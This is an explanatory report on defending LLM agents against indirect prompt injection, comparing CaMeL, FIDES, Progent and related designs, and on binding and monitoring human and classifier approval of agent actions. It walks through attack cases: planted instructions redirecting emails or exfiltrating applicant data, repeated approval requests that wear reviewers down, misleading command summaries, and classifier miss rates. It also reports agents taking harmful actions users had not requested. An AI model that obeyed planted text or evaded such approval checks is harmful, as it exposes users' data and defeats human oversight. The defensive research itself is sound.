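Filters also block text that the agent needs. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI had trouble distinguishing attacks from helpful instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in. Task success fell to nearly zero.

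Training and filtering can still help as extra layers. When Shi, He and colleagues added their own restrictions to the SecAlign-trained model, the success rate of attacks fell from 4.8% to 0.3%.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), restricts the system around the model. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how the parts work together:

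1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a Python program that specifies which tools to call and in what order.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. Tool results go into the program's variables, where the planning model can't see them.
3. When a step involves reading untrusted text, the program passes the text to a quarantined model, which can answer questions but can't call tools.
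4. The software attaches labels to each value and tracks which other values it depends on. The labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, can record where a value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the arguments and their labels against a security policy, and blocks the call if it breaks the policy.

The program exists before any outside text arrives, so that text can't add a tool call. It can only influence which of the program's existing branches runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity.

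A fixed program doesn't protect the data that passes through it. If the program sends a file to whatever address the quarantined model finds in an email, the email's sender can choose the recipient without adding a tool call. The labels and the policy check are meant to prevent this.

### A worked example

Consider the request "send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting". Suppose the meeting notes are in a file that every participant can edit, and that they contain Bob's address and the document's title. The planning model could write a program that finds the notes, has the quarantined model extract the address and the title, fetches the document, and emails it. The values would carry labels like these:

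| Value | Who could have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the notes | The user | The user |
| Meeting notes | Anyone at the meeting | Anyone at the meeting |
| Bob's address | Anyone at the meeting, through the notes | Anyone at the meeting |
| Document title | Anyone at the meeting, through the notes | Anyone at the meeting |
| Document | Its authors, and anyone at the meeting through the title | People with access to the document |

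Suppose that another participant, Carol, replaces Bob's address in the notes with a stranger's. The program runs as planned and prepares to email the document to the stranger. If the policy allows a document to go only to people who may read it, the software blocks the call because the stranger isn't one of them. It doesn't have to recognise the address as malicious.

The same policy can block an honest request. Bob may have asked for the document because he has no access to it, in which case the user would have to approve an exception. If her screen showed only "send to Bob", she might approve the stranger's address by mistake. The program would be safer if it took Bob's address from the firm's address book, because Carol couldn't then change the recipient by editing the notes.

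Carol could still change the title. If Bob has permission to read two contracts and she substitutes one title for the other, the policy allows the call and Bob gets the wrong contract. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this limit formally for dual-LLM agents. An injection can't add a call to a fixed plan, but it can make the quarantined model return a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

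Labels that follow only data can also miss leaks through a program's branches. Suppose a program emails a supplier only if private notes mention a delay. The email may contain nothing private, but a supplier who knows how the program works can infer the delay from receiving it. The email's labels wouldn't show this leak, because the notes affected whether the program sent the email, not its contents.

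### Extending CaMeL

CaMeL protects a single agent, but in many products one agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system with GPT-5.2 and gave every agent its own CaMeL protection. The user asked the main agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, and another could send Slack messages and email.

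The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The main agent's program copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the entire request as coming from its user, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Each agent followed its own plan, but the system had no check between them, where untrusted data became part of a trusted request.

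Multi-CaMeL, the proposed repair, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and its program handles the data later. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Because ordinary CaMeL already stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, the job-applicant case is better evidence of why the separate channels matter.

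*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a different addition to CaMeL, a check of the program before it runs. The developer states requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. The firm might require, for example, that a program never emails anyone outside the firm after reading payroll records. If CaMeLoT finds a path through the program that breaks the requirement, it gives that path to the planning model, which writes a new program. This avoids making model and tool calls for a bad plan. CaMeL still checks the program as it runs, because some values, such as an address found in the notes, aren't known beforehand.

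### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a planner developed at Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one tool call at a time, like an ordinary agent, rather than writing a complete program at the start. The surrounding software tracks how trustworthy and how confidential each piece of data is.

In one version of these labels, each value has a set of possible writers and a set of permitted readers. When the agent combines two values *x* and *y*, the software calculates the new sets as follows:

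readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x*, *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read an order list, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a price list. Only Ben and Carla may read a summary that draws on both. If each list's readers could also edit it, any of the four could have influenced the summary.

With these labels alone, once an agent had read one untrusted email, all its later decisions would count as influenced by that email, and the policy would forbid any action with serious consequences. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted values with variable names before the planning model sees them. The model can then pass an email's body to another tool by name without reading it. Trusted values stay visible, so the model can use them when it chooses the next step.

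Sometimes the planning model needs some information about a hidden value. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any of three recent emails contains a meeting request. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the emails and can limit that model's answer to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details, and the planning model passes them to the calendar without seeing them.

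A hostile email could cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no cannot contain new instructions. The firm can decide in its policy whether to accept that much influence. The influence adds up if the planner asks many questions, since five yes-or-no answers can select among 32 courses of action.

FIDES also permits leaks through branches, as in the supplier example. Costa and colleagues accept these leaks because preventing them would in effect forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had read something private.

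### Progent

Progent, built by Shi, He and colleagues, limits the agent's permissions for each task. An LLM reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted tool calls, with limits on their arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that the list doesn't permit. A developer can add Progent between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL requires a different kind of agent.

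In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The agent initially has permission only to find that email. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. The LLM proposes a new policy, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares it with the old one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent accepts a new policy *P*′ automatically only if:

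*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent can remove permissions on its own but needs approval to add any. The user would have to approve the tools for Alice's list. If one of the recent emails then led the LLM to propose a permission for forwarding the inbox, the solver would identify this as an expansion too. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of policy updates were expansions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hostile text in a tool result may lead Progent to relax its restrictions when it updates the policy. The solver prevents this only if someone refuses the harmful expansions. Shi, He and colleagues tested several setups on AgentDojo. When they approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, 1.0% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 2.5% when they left the initial policy unchanged, and 0% when a person reviewed the initial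 policy and every expansion. An ordinary user may review less carefully than a participant in a security experiment.

Progent also doesn't track where an argument's contents came from. If the agent may send Bob a message, hostile text can still change its contents. CaMeL and FIDES can restrict this further with a policy on the message body's labels, but many useful tasks, such as summarising an email for Bob, require untrusted text in the body.

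### Six design patterns

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent are meant for agents that handle many kinds of request. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current class of language models. They recommend building agents that can't perform arbitrary tasks. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to apply it:

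| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document misclassified |
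| Dual LLM | A planning model handles untrusted values by name, and a model without tools reads them | Make a value wrong |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's text before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the removal |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model read all the files, a hostile file could contain an instruction to send the others to an attacker. In map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and returns only a yes or no, so a hostile file can at most be wrongly counted as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by submitting a fake one.

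The furniture firm could use an action selector for a website chatbot that only links customers to their latest order or the password page. The pattern would be too narrow for the account manager's assistant, because the assistant has to draft replies based on what it finds. A fixed plan would suit many of her requests, as long as the recipient came from the customer's record.

### What the published tests measured

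The table gives results for systems that their designers tested on a benchmark. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate their patterns with ten case studies instead. Agent Security Bench (ASB) is another collection of tests for indirect prompt injection.

| System and test | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 0, down from 152 | 50%, down from 84% | Extra model calls |
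| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About the same | Approval for 6% of policy updates |
| Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | 3.9%, down from 70.3% | About the same | – |
| Multi-CaMeL, multi-agent AgentDojo | Five models | 0.0%, down from 12.9% | Lower, but only modestly for the strongest models | A redesigned agent |

The task success figures for FIDES are averages across AgentDojo's four environments, weighted equally. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic planner, but the basic planner had to obey the same policy checks. FIDES's success rate was 34 points lower than that of an unprotected agent. Hiding untrusted values accounted for about 24 of those points, and the policy checks for the rest.

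With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, the loss from hiding values fell to 6.3 points before the policy checks, because o1 was better at using variables and the quarantined model. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so the loss may be smaller with newer ones. But the policy checks can block a task no matter how capable the model is.

The security figures aren't comparable with each other, for several reasons:

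- Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A firm can't label its data this way, because it doesn't know where the next attack will appear.
- They also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, such as Slack messages that their policy allowed and attacks that changed only the agent's text. AgentDojo's own count for FIDES was 3.
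- Shi, He and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, so a careful user might do better than their main result.
- Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's data policies, so their rates measure the protection from a fixed plan alone.

When FIDES ran without its policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded, about as many as the 20 that got past a simple defence that removes unneeded tools at the start. FIDES still hid untrusted values, but nothing stopped the planning model from opening them and acting on what it read.

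Tests with fixed attacks may make all of these systems look more secure than they are. Ma, Li and colleagues independently tested five defences on a GPT-4o-mini agent, using attacks that adapt to the defence. All five had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near the minimum, but the adaptive attacks raised it against every defence except Progent. The attacker could see only whether an attack had worked, so one who knew Progent's policies might do better.

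Shi, He and colleagues also connected Progent to LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands, and around 1% of attacks succeeded there too. These benchmark runs don't show how Progent would perform in a product with real users. In February 2026, Li and colleagues concluded that nearly all the defences they tested were still far from ready for real-world use.

### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

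Li and colleagues mainly criticize AgentDojo for understating how much strict separation reduces task success. An agent asked to pay a particular bill in AgentDojo can predict from the request that it must read a file and then send money, whereas agents in AgentDyn discover necessary steps as they work. CaMeL kept much of its task success on AgentDojo but lost a large part of it on AgentDyn because it relied on its initial plan. Progent's task success also fell sharply, because it is harder for an LLM to assign the right permissions when there are more tools.

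How often such tasks occur depends on the definition. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring a plan that changes during the work. Costa and colleagues' percentages imply that about 20 of the same 97 are data-dependent. Their category is broader because it includes any task whose correct calls or final answer depend on the data the agent finds. Neither count measures how common these tasks are in a firm's daily work.

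A plan can often cover in advance the situations an agent might encounter, even when the task seems to require a new decision after every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes one plan with branches for different situations, and the program checks which branch applies. This worked for many tasks, and better prompts helped further. But with a vague request, the plan must cover far more possibilities. Three independent yes-or-no uncertainties give 8 combinations, and ten give 1,024.

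FIDES's restricted questions are another way to handle data-dependent tasks, because the planner can learn one fact and then decide what to do. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because they judged it unnecessary for most of the tasks. The argument that a yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction is sound, but their results don't show how many more data-dependent tasks an agent could complete with the feature.

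*Kaer* (2026) describes a newer system that can write another plan when a subtask fails. Its planner receives a report based on a fixed template, so an attacker can't pass free text to it. On a benchmark of 14 tasks, Kaer solved the same 8 with GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. These included two with requirements that were unknown at the start and two with unknown data. The six unsolved tasks typically needed details that the templates omit, such as where some data was stored.

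When the researchers let Kaer's failure reports contain free text, the reports became a more effective route for attacks than the ordinary data. This supports using templates, even though they make some tasks impossible. Kaer also can't recover from a plan that fails unnoticed. In one task about customer complaints, the plan omitted some necessary sources, but every subtask reported success, so Kaer never made a new plan.

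These replies reduce the problem but can't remove it, because in some tasks the user wants the agent to follow outside instructions. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says. FIDES blocked most of the banking actions after the agent had read the file. Costa and colleagues count this as intended behaviour, although it leaves the user's bill unpaid.

Such requests are also the most dangerous to allow. Ma, Li and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user had specified. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the outside text determine the action than when the user named the action, even if the agent had to find the details itself.

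The account manager can therefore make the assistant safer by asking for a specific action. If she writes "Deal with this customer's email", whoever wrote the email can choose what the assistant does. The software can set the actions in advance if she writes "Send this customer last quarter's orders", and it can take the recipient from the customer's record, so a hostile email can't redirect the message. But if an honest customer has asked the firm to copy in an accountant, the software won't include the accountant until the account manager adds the address herself.

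## Repairing the approval step

After the account manager has added the accountant's address, she still has to approve the finished message on her screen. Her approval protects the firm only if she can judge the request and the message sent is the one she approved. Many systems request approval too often or show too little information for people to judge well. Some also fail to guarantee that the approved action is the one that runs. These problems need separate repairs, because the software could still send a different message after showing a clearer screen, and guaranteeing that the approved message is sent doesn't help someone who has stopped reading the requests.

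Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found in *Approve What, Exactly?* that released products have lacked this guarantee. What ran could change after approval in four of the eight agent runtimes where they could measure this.

### Binding an approval to one action

Approval binding is the guarantee that the operation executed is the one the person saw and accepted. The software around the agent can provide it as follows:

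1. It records the complete operation, including the tool, its arguments, the target, the requester and the time when the approval expires.
2. It builds the approval screen from that record, not from the model's description of it.
3. Just before execution, it compares the operation that is about to run with the record.
4. If anything differs or the approval has expired, it stops and asks again.

Suppose the assistant proposes the customer's message at 10:00. The orchestration layer saves this record:

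| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Tool | Send email |
| Arguments | The subject, the full text and the attached order list |
| Target | The customer's address and the accountant's address |
| Requester | The assistant, in the account manager's session |
| Expiry | 10:15 |

The orchestration layer then applies a hash function to the first four fields. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, called a digest. The same data always gives the same digest, and changed data in practice gives a different one. If *r* is the approved record, *r*′ describes the operation about to run, and *H* is the hash function, the rule is:

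run only if *H*(*r*′) = *H*(*r*), the approval has not expired, and nobody has used it before.

The account manager sees both addresses, the text and the attachment, and accepts at 10:04. Before the message goes to the mail server, the software builds *r*′ from the outgoing message itself. Nothing has changed, so the digests match. The approval is unused and valid for another eleven minutes. The software marks it as used and sends the message. If the text or an address had changed, the software would have shown her the changed message on a new approval screen.

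The record has to cover the contents of files as well as their names, or someone could replace the order list after she accepted it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which each approval applies only to the exact bytes of a prepared file and works only once. Its designers added both rules after measurements showed that the system needed them. In *Agenra* (2026), an approval is used up even if the tool then fails. This is inconvenient, but a mail server may report an error after sending a message, and a second attempt could send it twice.

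Identical calls can also have different effects at different times. If the target were a mailing list, someone could join it between 10:00 and 10:04. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem "stale consent" and proposes a trial run to work out the effect before the person decides. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of cancelling the unshipped items in an order. The approval specifies which items to cancel, the refund and what must stay the same, so it no longer matches the order if one of the items ships in the meantime. In a lecture example from UT Austin, the approval similarly lists preconditions, such as no student having yet attempted the quiz an agent wants to publish.

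A binding check also needs a functionality test. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence that refused work stops and that authorised work completes. The furniture firm could test this by refusing one harmless message and approving another, then checking the mail server's records to see which was sent.

### Three designs for trustworthy approval

#### Approving the real command

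Coding agents often write the summary that appears in their own approval prompts, so a compromised agent can give a harmful command a harmless description. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes putting a separate program, called a mediator, between the agent and the machine. The mediator works out the effects from the command itself, including any script it would run, and shows them to the user. It ties the approval to a hash of the exact command. If it can't determine what a command does, it labels the command "uninspectable" and asks the user.

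Weng tested a prototype on two public catalogues of commands. One, GTFOBins, lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng derived 1,330 harmful commands from it. The prototype flagged 90.0% of these and let the other 10.0% through without a prompt. But it named a specific danger in only 405 of the 1,197 flagged commands. For the other 792, the user would learn only that the mediator couldn't explain the command.

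The other catalogue, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype labelled 87.0% of these uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on its trusted list, and let only 4.1% through without a prompt. All the harmful commands it missed ran through trusted tools. With a shorter list, the prototype would therefore miss less abuse but interrupt people even more, and Weng concludes that a mediator of this type can't avoid this trade-off.

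Neither percentage applies directly to daily work. The 87.0% may overstate the burden, since the catalogue covers more than 6,500 tools and most developers use a few of them repeatedly. The 10.0% may be too low for other harmful commands, because Weng improved the prototype after an earlier version let through 15.0% of the same catalogue.

The prototype also refused all three commands that changed after approval. Weng presents this as a demonstration that the hash check works, not as an estimate of its reliability. The check depends on the agent being unable to bypass the mediator and unable to alter or answer the approval screen. Weng assumed both protections and did not build them. The tests used a simulated hostile agent and no human reviewers.

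#### Approving what a web page will submit

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) implements this idea for agents that operate a web browser. A web page can label a button "Save draft" when clicking it transfers money, and an approval prompt based on that label would be false too. The card takes the recipient, amount and destination from the form the browser is about to submit. It appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't change it, and "Deny" is the default answer.

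The approval card shows a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or amount, or asked only for information. When the browser submits the form, the software compares the values being sent with the approved ones and stops if they differ.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card in 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks. Across five models and 293 trials, they found:

| Approval step | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
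|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary prompt, based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

A script played the user and refused every action that carried a warning. The 0% therefore shows that the software flagged or stopped every attack in the test, but not that people would heed the warnings. In the trials with the card, the agent reached the harmful step in 76% of attacks. If a person refused 60% of those actions, about 30% of attacks would succeed, and at the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, about 66% would. The comparison at submission would stop a few more attacks. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that a study with real users is still needed.

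Their final comparison covers the kind of action, the destination, the recipient and the amount. That suits a payment, but the sensitive part of the furniture firm's email is the order list, so the firm would also have to compare the message text and attachments. The researchers tested only one browser agent and did not systematically test pages that change after approval, which they left for later work.

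#### Requiring several signatures

Key-isolated threshold signing protects the proof that someone approved an action. The action runs only if enough approvers have signed it with secret keys that the agent can't reach. A hijacked agent therefore can't forge an approval, and if the threshold is two, neither can an attacker who steals one key.

The tool still has to check the signatures. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) describes tests that included several kinds of case where nobody could have produced a false proof that would pass the check. In these cases, the model Nemotron still proposed protected actions 40% to 50% of the time, and the tool stopped them by rejecting the invalid proofs. But the tool could not check whether a correctly signed claim was true, so it offers no protection when approvers sign a misleading request.

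Keeping a key in special hardware has a similar limit. Sambrook (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, points out that once a signing session is open, the hardware can't distinguish a request the user intended from one that came from text the agent read. If the user has committed to exact contents beforehand, software can compare hashes. Otherwise, in Sambrook's design, a person decides.

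### Asking less often and showing more

An accurate display doesn't make people read it, as the results from Anthropic's testers showed. Designers therefore also need to reduce the number of requests and make the remaining ones easier to judge.

#### Ranking requests by risk

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 products with approval prompts. Most ask for approval of individual commands or calls, but some, such as OpenAI's Codex, can run actions inside a sandbox without asking and request approval only for those that would reach outside it. The furniture firm could apply the same idea to email. The assistant could read the price list without asking, a reply to the customer's recorded address could need one click, and a message to a new address could open the full approval screen.

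The ranking has to reflect what an action can do. Users who tire of prompts often write their own rules, and these tend to be too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything.

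Software should also limit how many approval requests an agent can make, because an attacker could otherwise have the agent keep asking until the person gives in. Pollishetty and Cargill found no such limit within a run in any of the seven runtimes where they could measure it. Repeated requests also succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against ASU, a more secure approval system that they tested with a simulated human approver. Asking for confirmation on a second device was not measurably better than using a trusted screen on the same computer.

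#### Showing the combined effect

Requests that look harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. The account manager may let the assistant read a customer's orders and write to an outside address, but not want it to send the orders there. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that restates the user's intent and shows what the pending action would complete, given the earlier steps. A full log contains the same information, but the manager would have to piece it together herself.

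Some products let people approve a whole plan, so they make fewer decisions and have more context for each. The approval button should make clear what else it changes. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), accepting a plan also switches Claude Code to another permission mode, and one of the options starts auto mode, in which software decides most later requests.

#### Previews and undo

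A preview lets a reviewer judge an action's effects instead of predicting them. In the system described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a coding agent's command runs before review, and software reports its effects to an LLM reviewer. The reviewer also receives the user's task and checks for delayed effects, such as code set to run at the next start-up. If the reviewer allows the command, the system keeps the result. Otherwise, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.

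This works for changes to files, because software can restore an earlier copy, but it can't recall a sent email. The furniture firm could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that the account manager could cancel one, but she would have to notice the mistake in that time. A preview can also miss effects, and the reviewer is instructed not to treat a lack of observed network activity as proof of safety.

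#### Adding a second reviewer

If two people each caught 60% of harmful requests and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. At a catch rate of 13.6% each, they would catch only 25%. Real pairs would probably catch less, because both reviewers see the same screen and a message that fools one is likely to fool the other.

Requiring several approvals also adds delay. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies threshold approval to robots, estimates that checking *r* separate signatures takes about *r* times as long as checking one, but suggests that waiting for the supervisors may take longer than any of the computation. The account manager could reasonably ask a colleague before sending a customer's entire order history to a new address, but not before sending every reply.

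### Letting a classifier decide routine requests

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. The classifier checks each tool call and is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks a call, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

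In auto mode, a user's own permission rules still apply before the classifier does, except for rules so broad that they would allow any code to run. Auto mode is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

#### The comparison with testers

Anthropic also gave the classifier the dangerous commands that its paid testers had seen. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), while the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier's block rate did not fall in long sessions.

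The testers would have added little as a second check, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. Developers working in their own code might catch more of the commands the classifier missed.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in this experiment. The closest figure is for one customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, but it doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones.

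#### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. The agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. A model scored harm on a 10-point scale, and "seriously harmful" meant a score of at least 7, where 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

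Anthropic calculated these percentages only from sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, so they are not rates for Claude Code sessions in general. They also depend on how readily the system flags each kind of session. Suppose the two modes had the same number of sessions, with 63 seriously harmful ones in each, and the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

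The users may have differed too. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so people had chosen it, perhaps for different tasks or in better-protected environments. People may also leave auto mode running on longer tasks with more opportunities for harm, which could bias the comparison the other way. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity it tested, but that doesn't make the groups comparable. Showing that auto mode caused the difference would require randomly assigning users to the two modes, or at least comparing rates across all sessions for similar users and tasks.

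#### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic commissioned the safety company Apollo Research to attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never saw one set of these attacks. In that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, which is better evidence of improvement than a retest on known attacks.

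Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% with permission checks bypassed and no added safeguards, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. The effect of automatic review is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Codex's own automatic review. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, not against either reviewer.

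An independent stress test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave much worse results. Auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of authorised ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. It also dates from April, before the August version of auto mode. Still, it suggests that a classifier is far better at recognising obviously dangerous commands than at telling which of two similar actions the user wanted.

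The furniture firm's problem is of the harder kind because an email with a customer's orders looks the same whether it goes to the accountant or to a stranger. A classifier could judge the email only if its input showed which recipients the account manager had authorised. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most Claude apps, but its published results cover only Claude Code, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The firm could let a classifier approve replies to recorded addresses and have the account manager review messages to new recipients. Both decisions would need approval binding, because a message can change after a classifier accepts it as easily as after a person does.
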